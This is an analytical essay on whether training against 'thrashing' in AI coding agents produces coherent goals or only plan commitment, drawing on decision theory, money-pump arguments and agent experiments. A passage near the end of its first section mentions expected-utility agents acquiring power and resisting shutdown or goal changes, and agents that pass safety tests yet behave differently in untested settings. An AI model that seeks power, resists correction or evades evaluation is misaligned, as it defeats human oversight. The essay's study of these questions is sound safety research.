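# Does pressure against thrashing select for plan commitment or for a coherent utility function?

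## Thrashing, plan commitment and coherent utility

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it open files, run commands, read the results and act again, sometimes for hundreds of steps without human intervention. Such agents commonly fail by interfering with their own work. Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to speed up a slow module. Adding a cache would be enough, and the agent has the skill to do it, but it repeatedly rewrites the module around a cache and then reverts the file until its budget runs out.

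Thrashing means wasting effort by switching between plans, repeating steps or undoing one's own work without new information that justifies it. An agent that thrashes fails long tasks, so training that rewards finished tasks discourages thrashing. Some people who write about AI safety expect this pressure to also make an agent's preferences coherent, so that the agent comes to pursue unified goals. Others think that a habit of sticking to the current plan would earn the same reward and leave the preferences as incoherent as before.

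Real agents get stuck in this way. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, analyzed 4,000 attempts by two agent programs, SWE-agent and OpenHands, to fix reported bugs in open-source software. In one attempt, SWE-agent, running on the small model Devstral, failed 183 times to replace text in the same file and stopped only when it reached the cost limit. In another, SWE-agent, running on DeepSeek-V3, successfully edited a file, then restored the original after a series of tests failed. Liu and colleagues class both as inefficiencies, but only the 183 retries are clearly thrashing. Failing tests are new information, and undoing an edit that has just broken something may well be sensible.

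Software that watches agents for loops has to rely on rougher signs. In *Wink* (2026), which draws on coding sessions that users marked with a dislike, these include three or more similar tool calls in a row and repeated edits to one file. *TokenEconomizer* (2026) has a language model read a summary of the stuck agent's recent actions and write the agent a few sentences that name the loop and suggest a materially different next step.

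### Episodes, policies and outcome reward

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to scoring, and a trajectory is the record of the agent's steps in it. The agent's policy maps what it has observed to what it does next. Training adjusts the policy by running many episodes, scoring them with a grader, and making the choices that led to high scores more likely. Under outcome reward, the grader scores the result of an episode rather than its individual steps. For a bug fix, the score might be 1 if the project's tests pass at the end and 0 if they fail.

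Liu and colleagues describe two SWE-agent runs that fixed the same bug in the web framework Django with almost the same patch. The first run edited the file once and finished in nine steps. The second took fifteen steps, changed the file piecemeal and repeated a failed edit. Both count as successes, so training on outcome reward alone would not favor the first run.

Thrashing lowers reward only when it uses up steps that the task needed. Suppose the budget is 100 steps, a repair takes 30, and each round of rewriting and reverting takes 25. The agent can waste two rounds and still score full marks, but a third makes it run out of steps before it finishes. If the repair takes 80 steps, a single wasted round is enough to make it fail. Training pressure against thrashing should therefore be weak on short tasks with plenty of slack and strong on long ones.

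Liu and colleagues found more repetition and backtracking in failed runs than in successful ones, though the difference largely disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4, which explores and tests at length even when it succeeds. This correlation is weak evidence that thrashing reduces reward, since a hard bug can make an agent both wander and fail. Their intervention is better evidence. A monitor watched the agent as it worked, sent it a diagnostic message when trouble appeared and, where possible, rolled the trajectory back. Resolution rates on the troubled cases rose by 6.9% to 23.5%, depending on the model. Some of that gain may come from the hint in the message, but it is unlikely that all of it does.

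### Preferences and the money pump

Decision theory has its own picture of an agent that goes round in circles, and it traces the circling to what the agent prefers.

A utility function u assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of an option X is the average of these numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability: EU(X) = Σ p(o)·u(o), where p(o) is the chance that X leads to outcome o. An agent has coherent utility if one fixed u represents all its preferences, so that it likes X at least as much as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y). *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) stresses that only the agent's outward behavior has to fit these numbers, so the agent need not have them in its head.

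A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which *There are no coherence theorems* sets out, gives four conditions that preferences must meet for such a function to exist:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent likes at least one of them as much as the other.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, then it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when a lottery mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with some third option.
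- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and some other lottery between them is worse.

Preferences can violate these conditions by being incomplete or cyclic. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked without treating them as equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* gives the example of a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone might have no preference between the two, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Their preferences are then incomplete, because if they found the two equally good, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg. Cyclic preferences break transitivity, as when an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. No utility function can fit them, because the first two preferences require u(C) > u(A) and the last requires u(A) > u(C).

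The money pump is the standard argument that cyclic preferences harm whoever has them. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) retells the original version, set in 1955. A candidate holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers contract B, an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays much more. The candidate prefers contract C, an associate professorship at $5,500, to B because it carries more prestige for slightly less money, but prefers A to C, again for the prestige. A corrupt dean charges $20 to swap A for B, another $20 to swap B for C and a third $20 to swap C for A. The candidate now holds A again, is $60 poorer and still prefers B to A, so the dean can repeat the trades.

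Arguments like this are called coherence arguments. Their conclusion, according to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is that others can manipulate an agent without coherent utility into giving up things it values for no gain. That goes beyond the theorem, which relates preferences to utility functions and does not address losses. The pump needs the further assumptions that the candidate prefers each contract by enough to pay something for it and treats each offer as if it were the last. Gustafsson finds the basic version unconvincing, since a candidate who knew the dean's whole scheme could look ahead and refuse. He builds other pumps that work on agents with foresight, and he argues against the reply that an agent could escape by being resolute, which means settling on a plan at the start and keeping to it.

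The money pump also works without a dean. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* repeats a remark by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that a person who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time on taxi rides. The coding agent would waste steps from its budget in the same way if it had circular preferences among three designs of a module. Each rewrite looks like an improvement when the agent makes it, but after three of them the code is what it was and the budget is smaller. Stopping at any one of the designs would have been better.

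Some round trips are worthwhile. *Consistencies as meta preferences* points out that somebody who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep traveling. Going in a circle is wasteful only for someone who cares where they end up and gets nothing from the trip. In a task with outcome reward, only the final code counts, so an agent that undoes its own work in a long task incurs a loss like that of the money pump. But the cause may differ. An agent that had lost track of having tried the cache would produce the same trajectory, and so might an agent with no ranking of the designs at all.

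### Consistency within an episode and across contexts

"Consistent" can mean two things, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them. Within-episode consistency means pursuing one aim throughout an episode. Cross-context consistency means ranking outcomes the same way across episodes, wordings, tasks and starting points.

An agent can commit to plans without having a coherent utility function. If all three designs pass the tests, for example, an agent given a module in design A might rewrite it as B, check the result and stop. Given B, it would produce C, and given C, it would produce A. Each episode would contain one rewrite, with no dithering, and receive a full score. But the preferences implied by these choices form the same cycle that ruined the candidate. To detect it, someone would have to compare episodes with different starting designs, or feed the agent its own output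 and track how the design changes.

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026), in *Your Wish Is My Commit*, ran something close to the second of these tests. They gave coding agents small Java programs that were already clean and asked them ten times in a row to refactor the code, which means restructuring it without changing what it does. Measured code quality improved mostly on the first turn, but the agents kept editing. On the algorithm programs, GPT-5.4 later deleted an average of 13 code elements per program that it had added itself. Bringing back deleted elements was much rarer, at 1.32 per program for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 for two Claude models. Recognizing that a deletion is a reversal, rather than ordinary tidying, requires checking what the agent wrote in earlier turns. All ten turns belonged to one session, so this is not a test across separate episodes. Jiang and colleagues also attribute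 the behavior to over-compliance, meaning that the agent edits because somebody keeps asking. If they are right, the reversals are weak evidence of which version the agent prefers.

Plan commitment is a disposition to continue the current plan and reconsider it only under certain conditions, such as when a test fails or a deadline passes. It directly promotes consistency within an episode. Another possible condition is that an alternative looks better than the current plan by some minimum amount, called the switching margin. Developers can ask for commitment explicitly. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) includes instructions for coding agents to reason through a few questions about a bug before writing any patch, and then to "commit to one approach and implement it fully." An agent could follow that instruction fully and still choose one approach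 on Monday and a different one for the same bug on Tuesday.

### The two arguments

The case for coherent utility starts from the losses that thrashing causes. In a passage that opens a section of *Agency and Coherence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a capable but limited system as an "imperfect bounded shadow" of a higher structure, which he identifies with utility, and says the system's power comes from the coherence of its pieces. Nate Soares has made the related claim that the ability to carry out long tasks goes together with wanting things.

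U1. Thrashing lowers outcome reward on long tasks.

U2. Training on outcome reward therefore pushes agents away from thrashing.

U3. Agents thrash largely because their preferences are inconsistent.

U4. Training gets rid of the thrashing by making the preferences consistent.

U5. Preferences that have become consistent within episodes are also consistent across contexts.

U6. So agents that training has made reliable at long tasks have coherent utility, and pursue unified goals.

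The reply grants the pressure and disputes what satisfies it. One commenter on Soares's essay, *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, separates being able to pursue goals from having a goal. A person can take up some arbitrary aim and work at it for as long as it takes, the commenter observes, without their whole life serving a single objective. As an argument about training:

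P1. Thrashing lowers outcome reward on long tasks, and training pushes against it.

P2. Plan commitment can stop thrashing in an agent whose preferences are inconsistent.

P3. On the tasks used in training, such an agent earns as much outcome reward as an agent with coherent utility.

P4. Nothing else in training reliably favors coherent utility over plan commitment.

P5. So reliability at long tasks is weak evidence of coherent utility, and preferences may stay inconsistent from one context to the next.

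Both sides accept that thrashing is costly and that training works against it. The case for coherent utility depends most on the step from one episode to all contexts (U5). The money pump argument does not support that step, because cyclic preferences are punished only when a single agent completes the whole cycle of trades and bears the loss. The case for plan commitment is weakest at P3. A stubborn agent can stick to a bad plan, and if training tasks are long and varied enough, knowing when to abandon one may require a more stable sense of what is worth pursuing than any simple rule provides. The two dispositions are also compatible, since an agent with coherent utility may have good reasons to stick to its plans.

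The answer affects whether we should expect an agent that is reliable at long tasks to have stable aims outside them. If we should, a good record on month-long projects is also a warning sign. *There are no coherence theorems* rejects the coherence argument, but it notes that people usually infer that agents that maximize expected utility tend to acquire power and resources, and to fight attempts to shut them down or change their goals. If we should not, the same record is little evidence of what the agent would do with no task in hand, and the standard story of one hidden goal behind all its work loses much of its support. That would be only partly reassuring, because an agent whose preferences shift with the wording of a request may behave well in every safety test and differently in a setting that nobody thought to test. It would be just as persistent in pursuing whatever plan it picked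 up there.

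## Three causes of thrashing, only one of which is inconsistent preference

The case for coherent utility depends on the premise that agents thrash largely because their preferences are inconsistent (U3). If that is true, training that stops the thrashing has to change what the agents want. If they thrash for other reasons, training can address those causes without changing their preferences.

The coding agent that keeps adding and removing a cache may be doing so for any of three reasons, each of which needs a different fix. Its preferences may change as it works. It may see almost no difference between the two designs and keep re-deciding between them. Or it may have no usable record of having tried the cache.

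### Preferences that shift or run in a circle

An agent with cyclic preferences among three designs keeps rewriting because it always prefers another design to the current one, just as Omohundro's traveler keeps taking taxis because he always prefers another city. Two designs are too few for a cycle, but an agent can still go back and forth between them if its priorities depend on what it last looked at.

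Suppose the agent scores designs out of 10 for speed and for simplicity. The cached version gets 8 for speed and 3 for simplicity, and the plain version gets 3 and 8. After running a slow benchmark, the agent gives speed a weight of 0.7 and simplicity 0.3. The cached version then scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5 and the plain version 4.5, so the agent adds the cache. Next it reads the convoluted code it just wrote, and the weights swap. The plain version now scores 6.5 and the cached one 4.5, so the agent reverts the file. It then runs the benchmark again, finds it slow and adds the cache back.

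This agent reverses itself because its weights change, not because its measurements or memory are faulty. It may remember adding the cache ten minutes ago, so a fuller log would not help, and neither would more careful scoring. Fixing the weights would stop the reversals, because the cached version always wins with any constant weight on speed above 0.5, and the plain version always wins with any constant weight below 0.5. A switching margin of more than 2 points would also stop them, even if the weights kept swapping.

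*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) describes a robot with the same trouble, called policy oscillation. The robot can cross a grid to its goal by a short, risky route or a long, safe one. Its aversion to risk jumps after any sign of a threat and then fades, so its choice of route flips each time the aversion crosses a threshold, even though the map never changes. Howard suggests smoothing the aversion over time, setting a higher threshold for moving to the safe route than for moving back, and making the robot take several steps before it reconsiders. Of these, only the smoothing changes the robot's preferences. Howard also distinguishes policy oscillation from sensible adjustment, such as when a driver rushing to a dying parent, with the same goal throughout, may slow down where police are likely and speed up elsewhere.

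It is hard to say how often language-model agents thrash for this reason. The repeated requests for edits may be all that caused the reversals Jiang and colleagues recorded. A cleaner experiment would hold the agent's records and estimates fixed, vary only what it had just read, and check whether its choice flipped.

### Noisy estimates and constant replanning

An agent with consistent preferences can also thrash. Suppose it can reach a goal by either of two routes. Each route takes five steps and has a true value of 10, and the agent loses its progress on a route if it leaves it. Before every step, the agent makes a new estimate of each route's value and takes the route with the higher estimate. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1.

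On the first step the estimates might be 10.4 for route A and 9.7 for route B, so the agent sets out on A. On the next they might be 9.1 and 10.8, so it switches to B. Since the routes are equally good, each new comparison is equally likely to favor either one, and the agent switches half the time. The chance that it takes five steps in a row on one route is (1/2)^4, or about 6%, because it has to choose that route again at each of the four steps after the first.

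Suppose the agent has a switching margin of 3. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, so the alternative has to look better by more than two standard deviations before the agent switches. That happens by chance about 1.7% of the time. The probability that the agent doesn't switch is therefore 0.983 at each step and 0.983^4, or about 93%, over all four steps. With a margin of 1, the four-step probability would be 33%, and with a margin of 2 it would be 72%. If each route took fifty steps, an agent with a margin of 3 would finish without switching only 43% of the time.

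Other repairs also reduce thrashing. An agent that chose once and never reconsidered would always finish, and it would lose nothing because the routes are equally good. An agent that compared running averages of its estimates would complete five steps without switching about 49% of the time. The averages eventually become stable, but the early ones rest on only one or two estimates each. A real difference in value between the routes also helps. If one were worth 10 and the other 7, the original agent would take the better route on all five steps about 92% of the time, even with no margin.

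The agent's utility function is coherent throughout, with 10 for completing either route and nothing for completing neither. The agent lacks an allowance for the noise in its estimates and for the progress it loses by switching, so making its preferences more consistent would not help. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, however, is concerned only with whether an agent's outward behavior fits a utility function. On that reading this agent's behavior is incoherent, because it prefers finishing to not finishing but acts in a way that usually prevents it from finishing. But the reading makes U3 true by definition. It counts all avoidable waste as inconsistent preference, including waste from rounding errors or forgetfulness, so curing the waste no longer suggests that the agent has acquired stable goals.

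Howard's catalogue has several robots like this. In what he calls flip-flop, a robot stands at the start of two equally long corridors and replans its route at every time step. Its first step alternates between right and up because of rounding errors or the order in which the software stores candidate paths. In plan churn, the estimated costs of a few cells near the start fluctuate by about 1%, and the robot keeps rewriting the first three steps of its route for almost no gain. For both, Howard prescribes a switching margin and a short period of commitment, with exceptions for danger, a large gain and new observations. These cases illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about language models. Howard simulated neither of them; he simulated only a robot that takes long detours around places where it once found bad food.

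*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest parallel in language models. On hard mathematics and science problems, reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, changed their approach far more often in wrong answers than in right ones. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one approach that could have led to the right answer, according to two other models that judged each approach separately. When checked against known cases, those judgments were correct about 82% of the time.

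Wang and colleagues then made switching harder. For the first 600 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each new line of thought, they lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" enough to cut their odds roughly twentyfold. On problems from AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, the accuracy of QwQ-32B-Preview rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 73.8% to 74.8%, and it scored slightly below 73.8% when, instead of the penalty, it was given a prompt telling it to finish every idea.

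The penalty works much like a switching margin, since the model switches only when it strongly favors an alternative. It is also not designed to change what the model is trying to achieve. The improvement does not show that noise caused the switching, because the penalty might help a model that gave up too early for any reason. Some switching is also useful. *SteadyThought* (2026) likewise finds that models often reach a reliable line of thought early and then keep changing course, but it trains them to stay only at selected points, so that they can still leave a bad approach.

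### Lost and unused records

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at each step. When an agent's log outgrows that limit, the program around the model deletes or summarizes older entries, which developers call compaction or compression. Suppose the coding agent tries the cache, finds that it breaks another feature and reverts the file. Compaction then removes the record of both the attempt and the result. The agent now sees a slow module and no sign that anyone has tried a cache. A cache is the obvious fix, so the agent adds it again, which is a good decision given what it can see. Restoring the record or adding a note about what the cache broke would stop the repetition.

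Experiments that change only the record are good evidence for this cause. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that deleting the record of an agent's latest completed call raised the chance of an immediate repeat from 3.3% to 48.8%. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) restored the same saved state of a task and let an agent with the same preferences continue from either the raw history or a summary. The agents with the summary took more actions that were blocked or failed from the first step, roughly one extra for every nine continuations, and then did additional work to recover what they had lost.

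Some of this work is less wasteful than it looks in the log. *CliffCompaction* (2026) tested a coding agent on bug fixes with several kinds of compaction. With its full history, the agent reread files it had already opened about 11 times per bug. Methods that discarded the output of earlier commands added 3.8 to 5.0 rereads, while edits and test runs became less frequent. Rereading a file that is no longer in view isn't thrashing in the strict sense, because the agent needs the information and no longer has it, but it still uses up the budget. According to *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026), the drawback of compression is that an agent with few steps to spare has to spend some of them recovering lost information.

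Preserving an agent's plan did little to make up for removing older messages from its history in one experiment. *Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) compared four ways of managing the history of an agent running on Llama-3.1-70B. The agent did household chores in ALFWorld, a text game where it moves between rooms and picks up, heats or cleans objects. Each method had 150 runs, five on each of 30 tasks. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. With naive eviction, which kept only the standing instructions and the four latest messages, it succeeded in 22.0%. Keeping the plan as well gave 20.7%, and bringing it back in occasional reminders gave 24.7%.

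Mehta and Datta warn that the drop from 56.7% to 22.0% cannot be attributed to losing the plan. Naive eviction also deleted observations and past actions, and it changed how much text the agent had to work with. The paper gives no error bars because only the totals survive, without results for each task. The three methods with a shortened history differ by at most six successes in 150, which could easily be chance. The test measured success but did not count repeated or reversed steps, so the failing agents may not have been thrashing.

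Even so, the result counts against the idea that holding on to a plan is enough to prevent thrashing. A plan lists what the agent means to do, so an agent that cannot see which drawers it has already searched can follow its plan and search them again. Mehta and Datta recommend keeping the wider state of the task, including important results and unfinished subgoals.

An agent may not use a record even when it is in view. The agent that Chen and colleagues studied still repeated itself in 29.0% of runs with its full history available. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) counts 61 rereads in nine coding sessions. Of these, 24 were of material from before a compaction. The other 37 were of material the agent had already read since the compaction, though some may have been sensible checks after an edit. Four of the nine sessions had no rereads, though all had undergone compaction.

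### Why models repeat what they can still see

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme form of this failure, in which a model keeps repeating a passage even though every earlier copy is still in its context. They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times. When models always chose the most probable next token, the small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 30% of contest problems, while the larger model that had produced its training examples looped on 4%. If the small model had learned the larger one's behavior perfectly, it would loop no more often, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

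They built a toy task to show how such errors could cause loops. A small model learns to walk from a starting point to a hub with five branches, one of which leads to the goal. At each step in the training examples, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The model easily learns to jump back but fails to learn which branch is right, so it splits the 0.7 evenly among the five branches, giving each 0.14. Jumping back is then the most probable move at the hub, so a model that always takes the most probable move loops between the start and the hub. It reached the goal in about 5% of trials, whereas picking a branch at random would have succeeded in 20%.

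This model assigns 70% of its probability to moving forward, split among different ways forward, so it would be a mistake to infer that it prefers going back.

A second version of the experiment contained nothing hard to learn. In the training examples, the walk chose a branch at random, followed it to the end and, if the goal was not there, returned to the start and chose at random again. The trained model had slight biases toward some branches, which recurred each time it returned to the start. It entered its most visited branch almost 12 times per trial on average and reached the goal in only 44% of trials. Pipis and colleagues then trained a model on walks that favored untried branches. The repeat visits stopped, and the model always reached the goal. Both models could see where they had already been, but the next move depended on that history only in the second set of examples.

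Choosing the next token more randomly also reduced looping, both in the toy task and in real models. Pipis and colleagues call this a stopgap, because in the harder toy task the model still took 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner. They also acknowledge that the toy task leaves out much of what happens in real reasoning. They later corrected the paper after finding a bug in the training of the toy models, and their main conclusions still held after retraining.

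### What a log of reversals says about preferences

These mechanisms respond differently to randomness. Fresh random errors make the noisy route-chooser switch, so adding noise makes near-ties harder to settle. But an agent stuck in a repeated mistake may need noise to get out. In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated mechanical puzzle and sometimes told it the opposite of what its last move had done. With accurate reports, it solved the puzzle in 23.3% of runs. Success peaked at 2.85 times that rate when 40% of the reports were false, and repeated sequences of moves were least common at the same level. The exact peak means little, since the experiment used an older model and 30 runs at each noise level. But it seems unlikely that false reports helped by making the model's preferences more consistent.

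To find out why an agent is thrashing, an experimenter could restore it to the same state many times and offer it the same choice. If the agent were picking at random between two equally good options, it would give the same answer ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. An agent with cyclic preferences would choose the same way between any given pair every time, and the experimenter would see the inconsistency only by comparing its choices across pairs. Stable answers don't prove a preference, though. In the toy task with random branches, the model's favorite branch stayed the same from one visit to the next about 80% of the time, although its training examples favored none.

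The causes can also combine. Each time compaction deletes the reasons for a decision, the agent has to decide again from new estimates. If the options are close, the new estimates will sometimes favor a different one, so an agent with poor records will tend to switch more often.

Thrashing therefore shows that something is going wrong in how an agent decides or acts, but it is weak evidence that the agent's preferences are at fault. It supports U3 only to the extent that inconsistent preferences produce thrashing more often than noisy estimates, missing records and errors in learning do. If anything, the experiments here suggest the opposite, since agents did better when someone restored a record, penalized switching or trained a model to avoid branches it had tried, none of which required changing what the agent valued. Better evidence for U3 would be an agent that kept reversing itself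 even with a full record in view and options that differed clearly in value, and whose choice depended predictably on what it had just read.

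## How a commitment rule stops thrashing while preferences stay inconsistent

Some agents may thrash because their preferences are inconsistent, even if that is not the usual cause. Training might stop the thrashing by making their preferences consistent (U4), or a commitment rule might stop it without changing the preferences (P2). P2 is a claim about what is possible, so one worked example can establish it.

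### Where commitment rules come from

The philosopher Michael Bratman proposed that a plan can keep an agent steady, separately from what the agent wants. Most philosophers had explained intentions as combinations of beliefs and desires. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) reports that Bratman instead treated them as partial plans with a role of their own. Someone who has decided to fly to Sydney on Friday stops weighing Sydney against Melbourne and starts choosing a flight, even if Melbourne still tempts them.

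Computer scientists turned this into a design for software agents. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* specifies when an agent may drop a goal. In the strictest case, which Rao and Georgeff describe as fanatical commitment, the agent keeps a goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. With relativized commitment, it may also drop the goal when some other stated condition holds. For example, a robot that intends to cook for guests could drop the goal if it learns that nobody is coming.

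Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, explain why a working system needs commitment rules. Their example is a program, then on trial at Sydney airport, that works out the order in which aircraft should land. The wind may change while the program is calculating or while the aircraft are following its instructions. Decision theory would have the program choose again after every change, but this takes time, and the answer may be out of date when it arrives. An ordinary program would run to the end without checking whether its result was still useful, which risks failing at the task. Rao and Georgeff's solution is to store the current plan in a separate component, called the agent's intentions, and to limit how often the agent reconsiders it.

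The separate component for intentions matters for P2 because an agent could become steadier through a change to its intentions alone. In this design, an agent's desires can conflict, and the agent has no direct control over them. It does control what it does with its intentions, so Rao and Georgeff attach the commitment there. These are hand-built systems, however, and a language model has no labeled store for intentions. If a trained model is committed to a plan, the commitment might depend on the plan it wrote in its log or on a general tendency to continue what it has begun.

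Agents can have too little commitment or too much. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder and colleagues, 2020) describes a household robot that sets out for beer, turns back when asked to clean the house, and stops cleaning when a friend wants snow cleared from a car. After two software updates, it drops tasks less easily but cannot reschedule them. It starts a three-hour cleaning job at noon, misses the shopping it had planned for two o'clock, and so there is no dinner.

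### Four commitment rules

Plan commitment can take several forms:

- **Never reconsider.** Once the agent starts a plan, it continues until the plan is complete.
- **Reconsider on success or proven failure.** The agent continues until it believes that it has reached its goal or that the plan cannot reach it. Only then does it compare plans again.
- **Switching margin.** The agent compares plans before every step, but leaves plan X for plan Y only if it prefers Y by more than a fixed amount m.
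- **Resolute choice.** At the start, the agent considers every plan open to it, including what each would have it do at later choice points. It picks one whose result it finds acceptable and then makes every choice as the plan prescribes.

Resolute choice, in which an agent expects to keep to its plan, comes from the philosopher Edward McClennen. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, contrasts it with sophisticated choice, in which the agent uses its future preferences to predict what it will choose at each later point and works backward from there.

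Rao and Georgeff classify agents by what can make them drop a commitment. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops a commitment when they require it. An open-minded agent can drop a commitment when either its beliefs or its desires change.

Open-minded commitment would not stop every kind of thrashing. The agent described earlier cared more about speed after each slow benchmark and more about simplicity after reading its own code. Each shift would release it from its plan, so it would keep adding and removing the cache. A single-minded agent with the same shifting priorities would finish the version it had started. A commitment rule can stop thrashing that comes from inconsistent preferences only if a shift in preferences is not enough, by itself, to reopen the plan.

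### A worked example with cyclic preferences

Cyclic preferences can arise from a sensible-looking procedure. Suppose a coding agent compares three designs on speed, simplicity and memory use, and prefers whichever of two designs wins on more of these criteria. It ranks the designs as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | C | B | A |
| Simplicity | B | A | C |
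| Memory use | A | C | B |

B beats A on speed and simplicity, C beats B on speed and memory use, and A beats C on simplicity and memory use. The agent therefore prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, even though its ranking on each criterion is consistent. This is the Condorcet paradox from majority voting. Rabinowicz gives a version with 100 options and 100 criteria. Each option beats the one before it on 99 criteria, and the first also beats the last on 99.

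Suppose plans A, B and C each build one of the three designs. Each plan takes four uninterrupted steps, and an agent that leaves a plan loses all progress on it. The budget is 12 steps. The grader gives 1 for any finished design and 0 for none. The agent would give up as much as 0.2 to get a design it prefers to the one it has.

The program around the model assigns plan A. Without a commitment rule, the agent checks before each later step whether it prefers another plan, ignoring lost progress and the remaining budget. It takes one step of A, one of B and one of C, then returns to A, where it has to start again. After 12 steps it has started each plan four times without getting past the first step of any, so it scores 0, and a larger budget would not help.

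With a commitment rule, the same agent takes the four steps of A in a row, finishes at step 4 and scores 1. Any switching margin of 0.2 or more is enough to produce this result. An agent with coherent utility that valued the three designs equally would follow the same trajectory. A coherent agent that liked C best might switch once, after the first step, and finish C at step 5 for the same score. Outcome reward on this task therefore does not favor either kind of agent.

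The rules give different results when a plan fails. Suppose design A needs a software library, and an agent discovers after two steps of plan A that the library does not exist.

| Rule | All plans work | Plan A fails after two steps |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment | Never finishes | Never finishes |
| Never reconsider | Finishes A at step 4 | Never finishes |
| Reconsider on success or proven failure | Finishes A at step 4 | Finishes C at step 6 |
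| Switching margin of 0.5 | Finishes A at step 4 | Finishes C at step 6 |
| Resolute choice, with C as a fallback | Finishes A at step 4 | Finishes C at step 6 |

The agent without commitment never gets far enough into A to discover the fault. The agent that never reconsiders discovers it but continues with A anyway. The other agents switch to C, which they prefer to B. An agent with a margin of 0.5 can switch because a plan that cannot succeed is worth nothing, which makes C better than A by far more than the margin. A commitment rule can therefore respond to failure and still ignore the small preferences that make up the cycle.

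Looking ahead can also stop the thrashing. Suppose the agent has no commitment rule but checks whether a new plan fits into the remaining budget before switching. It switches plans as before for nine steps, which leaves it with one step of C done and three steps left in the budget. Starting A again would take four, so it stays with C and finishes at step 12. It scores 1, and its preferences are still cyclic. This is risky, because a single mistake in the last three steps would leave it with nothing.

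Resolute choice requires the agent to pick a plan at the start, which is difficult when each plan is worse than one of the others. Rabinowicz calls a cycle benign if at least one option is still worth choosing when all are available, and vicious if none is. A cycle that comes from majority comparisons is plausibly benign, with all three designs equally acceptable. In a vicious cycle, a resolute agent has no justified plan to follow. The other three rules avoid this problem by starting from whatever plan the agent has.

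### Paying to swap plans between episodes

We can expose the committed agent's cycle by letting it keep its assigned plan from one episode to the next and offering, before each episode, to swap that plan for another at a price of 0.1. The commitment rule does not block the swap, because it covers only plans the agent has already started.

Before the first episode, the agent pays 0.1 to swap A for B, then finishes B in four steps. It pays 0.1 to swap B for C before the second episode, and another 0.1 to swap C for A before the third. Over three episodes it earns 3, pays 0.3 and ends with its original plan. After 300 episodes it has paid 30. A coherent agent that preferred C to B and B to A might also pay to swap, but it would stop at C, having paid 0.2.

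If all three offers come before a single episode, the agent pays 0.3 and then carries out plan A, which it already had. Its payments therefore can't be defended as they could be earlier, when each one got it a design that it preferred to the one assigned.

Foresight would prevent this loss, but not the one in Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump. Adapted to the three plans, that pump starts with the agent holding plan A. The agent can pay 0.1 to keep A and end the offers. If it refuses, it can swap A for C for free. If it refuses that too, the last offer is a free swap of A for B.

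A sophisticated agent reasons backward from the last offer. There it would trade A for B, because it prefers B to A. Refusing C would therefore leave it with B, and since it prefers C to B, it would take C. So if it refused to pay at the start, it would end with C. It prefers A to C even at a cost of 0.1, so it pays to keep A, which it could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer.

An agent that uses resolute choice avoids this money pump, because it decides at the start to refuse all three offers and then does so. A commitment rule that lasted beyond a single episode could therefore hide the agent's cyclic preferences from anyone who made it the offers in sequence. It would not hide them from someone who offered one swap each to fresh copies of the agent with different plans.

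The same loss can arise when nobody has cyclic preferences. Rabinowicz describes a married couple who own things jointly but decide separately. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. If the couple start with A, the wife pays to swap it for B, the husband pays to swap B for C, and the wife pays to swap C for A. Each swap is sensible given the preferences of the spouse who makes it, but the couple end up back at A with less money. An agent whose preferences depend on the wording of a request resembles this couple, because it may rank its options consistently within every episode and still undo in one episode what it did in another.

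### Incomplete preferences

Incomplete preferences are easier to protect from thrashing than cyclic ones. In the earlier example, the cached version scored 8 for speed and 3 for simplicity, and the plain version scored 3 and 8. Suppose the agent doesn't weight the scores, and prefers one version to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Then the agent does not rank the cached version against the plain one.

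Such an agent can still end up with something worse than it started with, even if no single rewrite goes against its preferences. Suppose there is also a slower cached version, with scores of 7 and 3, which is worse than the original cached version but unranked against the plain one. The agent might rewrite the original cached version as the plain one, and then the plain one as the slower cached version.

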